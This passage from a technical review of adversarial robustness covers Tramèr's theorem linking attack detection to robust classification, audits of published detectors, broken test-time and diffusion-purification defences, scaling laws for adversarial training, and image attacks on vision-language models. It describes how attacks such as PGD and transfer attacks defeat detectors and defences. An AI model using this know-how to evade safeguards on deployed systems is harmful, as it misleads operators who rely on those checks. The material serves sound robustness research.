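Of the results for the three 2026 detectors, the verifier's come closest to showing that a detector really makes attacks harder. At least 96% of the attacks fooled the classifier, and on CIFAR-10 only 57% of those also got past the verifier at 8/255. But an attacker with copies of both networks can test images privately, as in the transfer attacks, and submit only one that works. Vashagh and Razavi-Far did not measure how much a second attempt on the same picture helps, or how much larger the change must be before nearly every image gets through.

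## Why detection is nearly as hard as correct classification

Researchers broke the detectors in the previous section one at a time, mostly with attacks designed for each one. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) gives a general reason to expect such failures. It proves that any detector that works against changes of size ε can be turned into a classifier that returns the right label under changes of size ε/2 and fails no more often than the detector. The classifier would be extremely slow, but it would need no new training images. Researchers know roughly how good the best robust classifiers are, so they can check whether a new detector's results imply a classifier far better than any yet built.

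### What counts as a success

Detection and false-alarm rates leave out whether the classifier behind the detector was right. The theorem uses a score that includes this. Write g for the classifier and detector together, so that g(x) is either a label or "reject". The system fails on an image x with correct label y if

g(x) ≠ y, or some x̂ within distance ε of x has g(x̂) ≠ y and g(x̂) ≠ reject.

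A system's robust risk with detection is the share of images on which it fails, and its robust accuracy with detection is the remaining share. The system can reject any altered image without this counting as a failure, however small the change, but it cannot score well by rejecting everything, because rejecting an unaltered image does count as a failure.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

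Suppose that an attacker has changed x by at most ε/2 to produce x̂. The new classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector system on x̂. If it returns a label, return the same label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and return the label it gives that image.
3. If it rejects every image in that range, return a random label.

On clean images this classifier is at least as accurate as the detector system, because it copies every label the system gives. If it returns a wrong label for x̂, one of three things must have happened:

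- The system accepted x̂ and gave it the wrong label. Since x̂ is within ε of x, the system fails on x.
- The system rejected x̂, and the search found an accepted image x′ with the wrong label. The distance from x to x′ is at most the distance from x to x̂ plus the distance from x̂ to x′, which is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε. The system therefore mislabels an image within ε of x, and again fails on x.
- The system rejected everything within ε/2 of x̂. That range includes x itself, so the system rejected a clean image, which counts as a failure.

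Every image that defeats the new classifier at ε/2 therefore also defeats the detector system at ε. The proof relies on the triangle inequality, which says that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. For example, if the detector is robust at 8/255, an attacker might move a pixel's red value from 120 to 124. The search can then move it by up to 4 steps in either direction, so it ends between 120 and 128, within 8 steps of the original.

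Tramèr compares this with error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits 0 as 000 and 1 as 111. One or two flipped digits cannot turn one codeword into the other, so the receiver can detect up to two errors. But the receiver can correct only one, by choosing the nearer codeword. If two digits of 111 flip to give 001, the receiver wrongly chooses 000. In the proof, a clean image corresponds to a codeword and an altered image to a garbled message.

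### Turning a classifier into a detector

The theorem also has a converse, in which a classifier robust at ε/2 gives a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects an incoming image x̂ if any image within ε/2 of it gets a different label. If an attacker changes x by up to ε and the detector accepts the result x̂ with a wrong label, then every image within ε/2 of x̂ gets that wrong label, including the one halfway between x and x̂. The halfway image is also within ε/2 of x, so the classifier was not robust on x. Tramèr states the converse for any measure of distance, but this argument needs a halfway point, which exists for the L-infinity and L2 norms but not for every measure.

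The converse has a drawback that the original theorem lacks. The detector rejects clean images that lie too close to a border between classes, so its accuracy on clean images can fall to the classifier's robust accuracy. When Tramèr wrote, the best CIFAR-10 classifier trained without extra images had about 79% robust accuracy at 4/255. A detector built from it would have 79% robust accuracy with detection at 8/255, but it might reject or mislabel 21% of clean images.

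Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) tried a practical version in *Two Heads are Better than One*, using PGD instead of the exhaustive search. Their system rejects an image if PGD finds a different label within a quarter of the budget. They report that rejection raised an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy at 8/255 from 44.8% to 63.4%. However, another table in the paper gives only 45.8% with rejection for what seems to be the same model under the same kind of attack, so the gain could be anywhere from 1 to 19 percentage points.

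Certified defences give a cleaner comparison because a weak attack cannot inflate their scores. Each image they count as robust comes with a mathematical proof that no change within the budget causes a failure. One certified classifier had 39% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, which by the converse implies a slow detector with 39% at 8/255. The best certified detector, built separately and fast enough to use, reached 37% at 8/255. When both budgets were doubled, the classifier had 33% and the detector 32%.

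The agreement is striking, although it rests on two pairs of numbers. Tramèr also points out that the theorem is less informative for certified defences, because unlimited computing time clearly helps with certification by making it possible to check every image within the budget.

### Fourteen published detectors

Tramèr used the theorem to check the results of 14 published detectors. Many of the papers gave separate error rates instead of the robust risk with detection, so he added the rates together:

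robust risk with detection ≤ F + M + E,

where F is the false-alarm rate, M the share of attacks that the detector missed and E the classifier's error rate on clean images. The sum may count an image twice, so the results may imply even more robustness than the formula shows.

Miller and colleagues published a CIFAR-10 detector in 2019. Their results imply a robust accuracy with detection of at least 75% against L2 changes of up to 2.9. By the theorem, a slow classifier would then have 75% robust accuracy against changes of up to 1.45. The best classifier known to Tramèr had 30% at that distance. The table gives percentages for Miller's detector and five others discussed earlier.

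| Detector | Dataset and budget | Robust accuracy with detection | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 2.9 | at least 75 | 30 |
| Feinman and colleagues (density and dropout) | CIFAR-10, L2 2.7 | at least 43 | 36 |
| Lee and colleagues (Mahalanobis distance) | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 20/255 | at least 81 | 59 |
| Ma and colleagues (local dimensionality) | MNIST, L2 4.2 | at least 99 | 72 |
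| Xu and colleagues (feature squeezing) | ImageNet, L2 1.0 | at least 67 | 54 |
| *The Odds are Odd* | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | at least 66 | 79 |

Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than the best one known, yet none of the papers mentioned this. The most likely explanation is that most of the papers tested their detectors only against fixed attacks. The designers could fairly reply that they never claimed their detectors would resist every attack.

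Adaptive tests can also be too weak. In 2021, Raghuram and colleagues adapted their attacks to their detector. On CIFAR-10, their classifier was wrong on 5% of clean images, and the detector missed 19% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 20%. These figures imply at least 56% robust accuracy with detection at an L2 distance of 4.0, whereas the best classifier had only 10% robust accuracy at half that distance. On MNIST, they allowed changes of up to 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so a competent attacker could have turned one digit into another.

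Passing the check is weak evidence that a detector works. *The Odds are Odd* is one of the two detectors that passed, even though Tramèr and colleagues had already broken it in 2020.

### A detector from November 2026

The same check works on the verifier in *Learning to Verify*, because Vashagh and Razavi-Far report all the necessary rates. On CIFAR-10, their classifier mislabelled 7.0% of clean images, and the verifier rejected 5.6% of clean images and failed to reject 57.2% of successful detector-aware PGD attacks at 8/255. These rates add up to 69.8%, so robust accuracy with detection against this attack is at least about 30%. It can't be much above 42%, because nearly all the attacks fooled the classifier and the verifier failed to reject more than half of those.

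By the theorem, the lower figure implies that a classifier with 30% robust accuracy at 4/255 exists. Existing classifiers are far better than that. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks the largest network of Bartoldson and colleagues first among the CIFAR-10 models on the *RobustBench* leaderboard. That network has a robust accuracy of about 74% at 8/255, and must do at least as well at the smaller budget of 4/255.

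The verifier's results are therefore believable, unlike most of those in the table, but they are far behind the leading classifier's. That classifier gives the right label for 74% of images at the full budget, without rejecting any. The verifier's system succeeds on at most 42%, even though rejecting an attacked image counts as a success. Its real score is probably lower, because each attack aimed at one preset wrong label and a real attacker could try all nine. In its favour, the verifier works with an existing classifier that the defender does not have to retrain, and both its networks are much smaller than the leading classifier.

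### Whether slow search could add robustness

One objection to the theorem is that the classifier it constructs may be impossible to run. For a CIFAR-10 image, the search covers 3,072 dimensions, and no known efficient method is guaranteed to find an accepted image there. Robust classification might be easy with unlimited computing time, in which case an excellent detector would imply nothing surprising.

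Tramèr replies that nobody knows how to turn extra computing time into robustness. The main limit seems to be data, as work by Schmidt and colleagues suggests, and the classifier in the theorem gets no extra images. It also uses its extra time only after training, which is probably less useful than unlimited time to train. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on what people have managed so far, and Tramèr presents it as evidence, not proof.

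Several defences already use extra computing time on each incoming image, either to clean it or to adjust the network. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, tested nine of them with attacks suited to each. All nine had lower robust accuracy than their designers had reported, and none improved significantly on the best ordinary networks. They took 2 to 518 times as long to run as the same network without the defence. The slowest had a robust accuracy of 3.7%, compared with a published 51%.

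Four of the nine methods made an already robust network slightly worse. One of these multiplied the computing time by 407 and lowered robust accuracy from 59.4% to 58.4%. The largest gain came from a cleaning method that raised a network's robust accuracy from 0% to 33.7% but took 176 times the usual computing time. Adversarial training achieves much higher robust accuracy without the extra computation.

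One error, in the evaluation of a defence called SODEF, was easy to miss. Its designers ran AutoAttack on the underlying network, then tested the full system on the resulting images. When AutoAttack fails to fool a network, it returns the original image, so most of these "attacked" images were clean. SODEF appeared to raise robust accuracy from 53.9% to 60.9% in this test. On a test set in which PGD had altered every image, its robust accuracy was 52.2%.

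### Cleaning images with a diffusion model

Diffusion purification is the best-known defence of this kind. It adds random noise to the incoming image, which partly masks the attacker's changes. An image generator then removes the noise step by step, and the classifier labels the result. Like the search in the theorem, this moves an altered image towards one the system handles well. But *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that such cleaning rarely restores the original image, and mostly smooths the attacker's changes.

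DiffPure, an influential version, had a published robust accuracy of 70.6% on CIFAR-10. Later tests lowered this considerably:

- *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) showed that AutoAttack, which the original paper had used, succeeds less often against these defences than PGD with gradients averaged over many random draws.
- Improved attacks in *ADBM* (2024) gave between 42% and 49% at 8/255. Adding more noise raised robust accuracy but lowered accuracy on clean images from 92% to 88%.
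- *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a figure of 16.8% when the test removes the effect of randomness. An attacker who cannot predict the random draws would do less well than this.

Early estimates were too high partly because testers often used a shortcut from Athalye and colleagues, which ignores the cleaning step when calculating gradients. The shortcut works for blurring and compression but poorly for diffusion models, which noticeably change even clean images. Exact gradients take a lot of computation. In *Keep It Real* (2025), a successful attack on a diffusion purifier could process only about 16 images a day on one A100, a processor widely used for AI. Published figures for these defences may therefore still be too high.

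Simpler cleaning methods are easier to test and do worse. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) studied attacks on AI agents that browse web pages and found that accuracy with JPEG compression fell from 40% to 8% when the attacker expected the compression. Extra reasoning also seems to help less against altered images than against text, according to *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025).

None of these systems runs the exact search in the theorem, so their failures cannot show that the search would be useless. But the systems are the closest thing to a test of the objection, and their results give little support to the idea that search after training would greatly improve robustness.

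### A task where late computation provably helps

Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, studied defenders and attackers with limited computing power. They proved that, under their definitions, detecting attacks and answering correctly despite them are equivalent for classification. But for some tasks with many correct answers, a defender can answer correctly by computing after the input arrives, even though it cannot detect the attack.

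*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025), a later version of the work, constructs a task in which every correct answer advances a long calculation by some steps. The attacker feeds a fixed model's answers back to it until the calculation reaches a point that the model's training did not cover. Encryption hides how far along the calculation is, so the model cannot recognise the dangerous input. A defender who can calculate after receiving the input carries out the missing steps, which takes roughly the square root of the work used in training.

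This result does not contradict Tramèr's theorem, which covers small changes to natural inputs, because here the attacker may submit any input. The construction also depends on cryptographic assumptions and on a task designed for the proof, so it is weak evidence about whether extra computation would help a model recognise photographs.

### Cases the theorem does not cover

The theorem doesn't cover patch attacks because patch size does not obey the triangle inequality. Suppose the attacker may alter one square of 10 by 10 pixels. If the attacker alters a square in the top left corner and the search alters another in the bottom right, the smallest square that contains both covers the whole image, so the combined change isn't a patch of twice the size. A detector could therefore, in principle, be much better at detecting patches than the best classifiers are at correctly classifying images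 that contain them.

The theorem also doesn't account for the harm that rejecting an image can do. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) give the example of a car that rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign and has to hand control to a person. They tested a defence called CCAT on MNIST at an L-infinity budget of 0.4, and it had 75.5% robust accuracy with detection. Yet for 99.3% of the test images, some change of 0.02 or less made CCAT reject the image, so someone who only wanted to disrupt the system could do it with changes nobody would see.

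Chen and colleagues also consider a system that must return the right label for changes up to a fraction α of the budget ε and may reject only larger ones. For problems with two classes, their theorem implies that a classifier robust at (1 + α)ε/2 is enough to build such a system, and that no better guarantee is possible in general. At a budget of 8/255, the classifier must be robust at 4/255 if α is 0 (the original converse), 6/255 if α is one half, and the full 8/255 if α is 1. Being able to reject images therefore helps less as the system has to accept more of them.

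A defender who can wait for a batch of images can train the model on them, without their labels, before it answers, as Palumbo and colleagues do. Their theory shows that combining this with rejection can protect against changes three times as large as training on the batch alone can, although the procedure sometimes finds no suitable model. On CIFAR-10 the combination had 73.9% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255, below the 79% that the best classifier at the time had at half that budget. Leaving the batch out of the training lowered the figure only to 72.5%. Most of the benefit probably came from rejection and from training the final model after the attack, so the attacker did not have it.

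Finally, the theorem concerns the worst change within the budget, which many attackers, like the phishing gangs in NIST's example, will not find. A detector that an expert could always beat may still stop these attackers, and the proof gives no reason to doubt the detector's results against an attacker who does not know it is there.

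## How robustness changes with model size, training data and computation

More parameters, more training images, and more computation before answering might each make a vision model harder to fool. How much they help depends mostly on whether the model has trained on adversarial images.

### Larger models without adversarial training

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on size alone. It compares 36 image classifiers with between 20 million and 2.9 billion parameters, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The tests covered random shifts in colour and brightness, two families of overlaid see-through geometric patterns, manipulations based on a collection of everyday photographs, corruptions such as blur, and artistic versions of the usual objects. The success rate was the share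 of images that a model first classified correctly and then got wrong.

On average, the success rate fell as the number of parameters N rose:

success rate = 141.18 − 13.39 · log₁₀ N.

This fit gives a rate of about 34% for a model with 100 million parameters and 21% for one with a billion, so each tenfold increase in size lowers the rate by about 13 percentage points. In a similar fit for training data, the rate falls by about 3 points for each tenfold increase in images.

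Larger models also tend to be trained on more data, so these two figures overlap. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, the effect of size hardly changed, at 12.5 points, but the effect of data dropped to about half a point. The choice of images seemed to matter more than their number. Attacks on the most robust classifier, DINOv2-G, succeeded 10.3% of the time after it was trained on 142 million carefully selected images. Two models of about the same size needed roughly 155 times as many images to come close to that.

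However, nobody optimised these changes against the models. Zimmerli and colleagues call them black-box attacks, but every change was either random or fixed in advance, which makes them closer to natural corruption than to PGD. They say the trends still need testing with gradient-based attacks.

Large models without adversarial training do badly on images optimised to mislead a model. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* tested two of them on Attack-Bard, a set of 200 photographs that other researchers had altered using surrogate models, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Accuracy fell from 63.5% on the original photographs to 27.0% on the altered ones for Llama 3.2 Vision (90 billion parameters), and from 57.0% to 13.0% for Qwen2.5-VL (72 billion). These are relative losses of 57% and 77%, whereas the best classifier in the other study lost about a tenth of its accuracy to changes not aimed at it.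 The formula above would give an attack success rate below zero for both models.

The comparison is a somewhat unfair test of the formula, because many of the parameters in these two models are used to write text, and because no such straight line could hold at every size. It still shows that the result for noise and patterns reveals little about robustness to optimised attacks. The transfer tests by Jia and colleagues are consistent with this, since their attack worked equally well on the 7-billion- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL. Zimmerli and colleagues also cite work on language models in which larger size did not consistently improve robustness.

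Training a model on a disturbance can make up for its small size. Zimmerli and colleagues further trained ResNet50, a classifier with only 26 million parameters, on photographs covered with one kind of geometric pattern. It then handled that pattern about as well as the best of the other classifiers they compared with people. It also coped with patterns of other shapes and sizes, but not with patterns in new colours.

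### How adversarial training works

Adversarial training applies this idea to the worst change an attacker can find. Write θ (theta) for the network's weights. The aim is to find

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

The part in square brackets is the attacker's problem, which is to find the permitted change δ that raises the loss most on one image. The minimisation outside it is the trainer's problem, which is to find the weights for which those worst losses are lowest on average. Nobody can solve either problem exactly, so in practice training alternates between them:

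1. Take a batch of images with their correct labels.
2. Run PGD on each image against the network's current weights.
3. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, keeping the original labels.
4. Take the next batch and attack again, because the weights have changed.

Suppose a network gives a photograph of a horse a 90% probability of being a horse, for a loss of about 0.1, but a PGD attack can lower that probability to 10%, for a loss of 2.3. Ordinary training would barely change the weights, since the network's prediction on the clean image is already nearly right. Adversarial training would change them more, because it uses the loss on the perturbed image.

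Adversarial training needs fresh attacks because a network could otherwise learn to resist one fixed set of altered images and remain vulnerable to slightly different ones. Generating these attacks takes most of the computation. Bartoldson and colleagues measure computation in forward passes, each of which is one run of the network on an image. An ordinary training step takes the equivalent of about three: one to get the answer and two to compute the gradient for the weights. In their version of adversarial training, a ten-step attack takes about 21, and the weight update takes six because it uses both the clean and the attacked image. The total is 27, or nine times the computation of an ordinary step.

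That version is TRADES, which minimises

L(f(x), y) + β · max over δ of KL(f(x), f(x + δ)).

KL is a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The first term rewards the right answer on the clean image, and the second penalises differences between the model's answers on the clean and attacked images. A larger β (beta) favours robustness over clean accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues used a β of 5.

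### A scaling law for CIFAR-10

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's performance from its size and training data. To derive one for adversarial training, Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight sizes of WideResNet, an image classifier common in robustness research, with 6 million to 316 million parameters. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so they used image generators to make up to 100 million more for each run.

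The generated images varied in quality, which they measured by FID. This is a distance between the statistics of generated images and those of real ones, and an FID of 0 would be a perfect match. Their generators ranged from 35.54 to 1.65. Writing N for the number of parameters, D for the number of training images and q for the FID, their fitted law is

L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 · (1 + q)^(−0.28) / D^0.23 + 0.48 · (1 + q)^0.16.

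L is the TRADES loss on attacked test images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the training set grows. The last remains however large both become, and only better images can lower it. A straight line converts the loss into accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L.

The largest network had 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million images, some of them repeats. With an FID of 1.65, the three terms are about 0.06, 0.08 and 0.56, which gives a predicted accuracy of about 74%. Measured accuracy under AutoAttack was 73.71%, about 3 points above the previous record.

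The same formula predicts that unlimited parameters would add about 4 points to this network's accuracy. Unlimited images of the same quality would add almost 6 more, and perfect image quality another 6, for a ceiling of about 90%. Doubling the network's current number of parameters would add only about 0.7 of a point, and doubling the number of images about 0.8.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human-level accuracy would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, even with perfect training images. This is roughly 700 million times the computation their best network needed, and 25,000 of the leading AI processors of 2024 would take about 3,000 years to complete it. Under the formula, this computation would train a network with trillions of parameters on tens of trillions of small pictures of animals and vehicles.

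### Smaller networks with more images

The law also gives the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation between network size and data. Training a network of size N on D images takes about 7,822 · N · D operations, so a network half as large can process twice as many images with the same amount of computation. With good images, the best split increases both at about the same rate, so a hundred times the computation would allow a network about ten times larger and about ten times as many images. With the worst generator, the best split put more of the extra computation into size, because the network learned less from additional poor images.

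By this standard, the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters and a robust accuracy of 70.69%, was too large for its training. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million parameters. The smaller network could process more than three times as many images, and its robust accuracy was 71.59%. They also calculate that a network half the ideal size needs only about 10% more training computation to reach the same loss, which is worthwhile if the network will be run many times.

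Comparing the networks by parameter count alone would have led to the opposite conclusion. The result also suggests that the minimum size in Bubeck and Sellke's smoothness theorem did not limit the larger network.

### How firm the 90% ceiling is

The estimated ceiling depends on the type of formula used. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a plain power law, which has no constant term and so lets the loss fall towards zero, and two formulas that include a minimum loss. For training with 10²⁵ operations on images from one of their better generators, the plain law predicts a loss of 0.50, or about 88% accuracy. The other two predict losses of 0.61 and 0.63, or about 80% and 79% accuracy.

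The largest run used about 10²¹ operations, so it is hard to tell from the data which of these forecasts is right. The conversion from loss to accuracy is also uncertain this far beyond the observed range, and at zero loss it would give an impossible accuracy of 126%. Even the two formulas that include a minimum loss give slightly different ceilings on accuracy, about 90% and 87%.

A small test with human viewers gave a similar limit because some of the attacked images were invalid, which is a separate reason to expect a ceiling on robustness. The scaling law also estimates the computation needed to get near that ceiling, which is enormous under any of the formulas that include a minimum loss. But all the runs used one family of networks on one dataset of tiny images, and a better training method could change the constants in the scaling law.

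### Computation without new images

Another forecast from about the same time was gloomier. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 CIFAR-10 models. They varied the size of the network from 36 million to 266 million parameters, the number of attack steps from 1 to 10, the loss, the length of training, and whether the training set included a million generated images. They then took the best model at each level of computation C and fitted

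robust accuracy = 50.86 · C^0.01.

With an exponent of 0.01, ten times the computation multiplies accuracy by 1.023, so a model at 60% would reach about 61.4%. Raising accuracy from 60% to 70% would take about 5 million times the computation. The published exponent has only one significant digit, so the multiple could be from about 30,000 to about 24 trillion. The electricity bill rose almost in proportion to the computation.

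A few months later, Bartoldson and colleagues passed 73% with far less extra computation than that, probably because they increased the number of different training images along with everything else, to 300 million. Debenedetti and colleagues used at most a million generated images, and much of their extra computation went into longer attacks and more passes over the same images. Their own results support this explanation. Robust accuracy rose faster with computation when they included the generated images, and in those runs network size mattered more than the choice of loss.

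Debenedetti and colleagues also could not reproduce an earlier team's result of 63.58% robust accuracy for a 266-million-parameter network trained with a million generated images. They rebuilt the method from the paper and its code, checked it repeatedly, and got 59.92%. This 3.7-point gap is larger than the 73.71% network's improvement over the previous CIFAR-10 record. Small improvements between papers may therefore come as much from details of the training setup as from the proposed method.

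### Records on CIFAR-10

Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network had a robust accuracy of 44% against perturbations of up to 8/255. RobustBench lists 59.53% for a network from 2019, and the record was about 71% in 2023 and 73.71% in 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* gave a ranking in 2026 in which the 2024 network was still first.

Progress has slowed. The record rose by about 15 points in the first two years of that period, then by about 14 in the next five. The best network still fails on more than a quarter of the test images when an attacker can read its weights, though it classifies 93.68% of them correctly when they are unaltered. CIFAR-10's images are also tiny, so these results are weak evidence of how robust models are on the large photographs that most commercial models handle.

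### Adversarial training on a billion photographs

In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues trained vision transformers with up to a billion parameters on more than a billion images. Using full-size images and stronger attacks throughout would have taken about 250 times as much computation as the previous best model. They reduced that to about 12 times by training in two stages. Most of the training used images shrunk to as little as 84 pixels across and attacks of only one or two steps. A much shorter second stage used full-size images and three-step attacks.

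Web images come with captions instead of class labels. For these, the attack altered each image to make it match its caption less well, as measured with a frozen CLIP text encoder, and the network learned to restore the match.

The largest model had a robust accuracy of 71.0% under AutoAttack at the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255, up from the previous best of 59.6%. Clean accuracy also rose, from 78.9% to 83.9%. Against L2 attacks, which the model had not trained on, its robust accuracy was 70.4% at a budget of 2, compared with 56.2% for the best earlier model trained only against L-infinity attacks. The 71.0% is not comparable with the 73.71% on CIFAR-10, because the budgets, images and number of classes differ.

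Wang and colleagues varied model size, training data and length of training, in some comparisons changing only one of them. The table shows robust accuracy, in per cent, under a 20-step PGD attack. All the networks trained on the standard 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, and some also trained on the extra images listed.

| Network | Extra training images | Images processed | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
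| Base | none | 0.3 billion | 52.5 |
| Large | none | 0.3 billion | 54.7 |
| Huge | none | 0.3 billion | 54.9 |
| Large | 13 million | 0.3 billion | 56.1 |
| Large | 13 million | 0.8 billion | 58.3 |
| Huge | 13 million | 0.8 billion | 60.5 |
| Large | 400 million | 2.6 billion | 62.2 |
| Huge | 1.3 billion | 5.2 billion | 68.2 |

A larger network helped little without more data and longer training. Going from the Large to the Huge network took more than three times the computation but added only 0.2 points with the standard photographs. With 13 million extra images and longer training, the same change added 2.2 points. The Large network gained 1.4 points from more varied images, even when it processed the same total number, and another 2.2 from longer training on them.

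The best result in the table came from increasing everything at once, so it is impossible to tell how much of the last improvement came from model size. Another comparison gives a rough indication. After some extra training at higher resolution, the Huge network had 69.8% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. A still larger network, trained with the same images and schedule, had 71.0%. The additional parameters added 1.2 points and required about 60% more computation.

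Wang and colleagues saw no sign of robustness levelling off up to 5 billion processed images, which is more encouraging than the CIFAR-10 results. One plausible reason is that photographs from the web are more varied than generated CIFAR-10 images, which come from models trained on a small set of pictures.

### Evidence that data is the main limit

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, tested the effect of data more directly. They used networks built so that the vector of output scores never changes by more than the image does, in L2 norm. If an attacker changes the image by at most ε, the gap between two scores can therefore change by at most √2 · ε. Their budget was ε = 36/255, or about 0.14, so no attack within this budget can change the classifier's answer if the correct label leads by more than 0.2. The share of test images that meet this condition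 is the certified robust accuracy.

Researchers trained models on subsets of CIFAR-10 of different sizes. Whenever they halved the training set, they doubled the number of passes over it, so the total computation stayed the same. Doubling the number of images raised certified robust accuracy by about 5 percentage points. Adding computation without adding images helped much less, and the benefit soon levelled off.

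Prach and Lampert conclude that network capacity is not the current bottleneck, though they expect larger networks to help once there is much more data. After long training, one of the networks classified almost every training image correctly with a guarantee against changes of size 1, about seven times the budget, but its accuracy on test images was far lower. Schmidt and colleagues had seen the same gap in an adversarially trained network.

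The gain of 5 points per doubling cannot continue. Across MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, accuracy followed an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then steadily, then flattening near the top. Bartoldson and colleagues' formula gives less than 1 point per doubling at 500 million images. The two results use different measures, but they are consistent if CIFAR-10's original 50,000 images lie on the steep part of the curve and the record network's training set lies on the flat part.

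### A case where robust learning needs almost every example

Prach and Lampert also prove that the need for data can grow far faster than the square-root rate in Schmidt and colleagues' model. In their example, each input consists of d numbers. All but the last are +1 or −1, chosen at random, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to each combination. The last number is tiny, and its sign reveals the label.

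An ordinary classifier can label every input correctly using only the last number. An attacker can erase that number with a tiny change, so a robust classifier has to use the rule that links the other numbers to the label. A classifier that applies this rule is perfectly robust, but the rule is arbitrary, so seeing the label for one combination of numbers doesn't help predict the label for any other. When each input has 21 numbers (d = 21), there are about a million combinations. A training set of 10,000 examples covers at most 1% of them, and a learned classifier can do no better than chance on the rest, so its robust accuracy is at most about 50.5%.

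A network can classify CIFAR-10 images fairly accurately from components that vary little between images. Prach and Lampert split the images into principal components and removed the 512 with the most variation. The remaining components held only about 2% of the variation, so a small change could overwhelm them, but an ordinary network trained on them was still about 85% accurate. The 16 components with the most variation held 72% of it but supported only 43% accuracy on test images.

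They then built a training set from the 16 strongest components and the weak ones, but not those in between. An ordinary network reached 86% accuracy on it, while a robust one reached a certified accuracy of 35%. Much of what makes CIFAR-10 easy for ordinary networks is therefore too faint for a robust network to use. This agrees with Ilyas and colleagues' account of patterns that people do not see. It also helps explain why robust networks need more images, since they have to rely on patterns that are harder to learn.

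### More computation for each answer

A model can also spend more computation after it receives an image, for instance by writing out its reasoning before it answers. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* describes a 2025 OpenAI study (Zaremba and colleagues) that tested this with the Attack-Bard photographs. The photographs fooled a version of OpenAI's o1 model 46% of the time with little reasoning and 39% of the time with the most reasoning reported. By comparison, more reasoning had reduced the success rates of many text attacks to nearly zero.

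*Get RICH or Die Scaling* proposes that reasoning helps only when the model can still extract useful information from the attacked image. The paper tests this on three versions of LLaVA, an open vision-language model. The original had no adversarial training. FARE-LLaVA's image encoder had brief adversarial training at 2/255. Delta2-LLaVA had adversarial training at 8/255, both when its encoder learned from web images and when the whole model learned to follow instructions.

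Under attack, the models averaged 1.0, 20.1 and 61.5 across four captioning and question-answering tests. Captioning scores are not percentages, so the averages are useful mainly for ranking the models. On one of the question-answering tests, accuracy was 0% for the original model and 61% for Delta2-LLaVA.

The next table gives the models' percentage accuracy on the Attack-Bard photographs when they chose from 30 labels, either at once or after describing the image.

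| Model | Clean, at once | Clean, with reasoning | Attacked, at once | Attacked, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 69.5 | 82.0 | 38.0 | 44.5 |
| FARE-LLaVA | 61.5 | 71.0 | 56.0 | 65.5 |
| Delta2-LLaVA | 62.0 | 72.5 | 62.0 | 73.0 |

Reasoning improved the original model by 12.5 points on clean photographs but only 6.5 on attacked ones. The two adversarially trained models gained as much on attacked photographs as on clean ones, or slightly more. The team considers only those two models' gains on attacked photographs statistically significant.

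With 200 photographs, though, the difference between a gain of 6.5 points and one of 11 is nine photographs. The table is much stronger evidence that adversarial training helps than that it interacts with reasoning. Without reasoning, Delta2-LLaVA scored 17.5 points higher on the attacked photographs than the original model did with reasoning. Results for the two very large models were similar, with reasoning raising accuracy on attacked photographs by half a point for Llama and 5 points for Qwen.

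Adversarial training also made both models about 8 percentage points less accurate than the original on clean photographs when they answered immediately.

### What reasoning has to work with

One of the attacked photographs shows an American coot, a black water bird. The original LLaVA described it as "a colorful abstract representation of a person swimming". Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had to pick a label from that description without seeing the picture, chose "seashore", even with extended reasoning. Delta2-LLaVA described a black bird, possibly a duck. Claude picked the wrong bird from that description when it used little reasoning, but picked the coot when it used more.

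The team found the same pattern in InternVL 3.5, a 20-billion-parameter model designed for long reasoning. Thousands of extra words per image brought little benefit until the team gave its image encoder brief adversarial training. Shown an attacked picture of a weevil, a beetle with a long snout, the retrained model mentioned the snout 28 times and answered correctly. The original model mentioned it four times, stated that it was absent and answered incorrectly.

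Attacks that use the model's own gradients are a harder test. The team asked the models about an object's shape, colour or texture and used PGD to force a chosen wrong answer. To add computation, they repeated a written description of the correct answer in the prompt, with an instruction to trust the text over the picture if the two conflicted. The table shows the average number of PGD steps needed for the attack to succeed, at a perturbation budget of 64/255.

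| Model | No description | Description given five times |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| FARE-LLaVA | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA | 25.4 | 63.2 |

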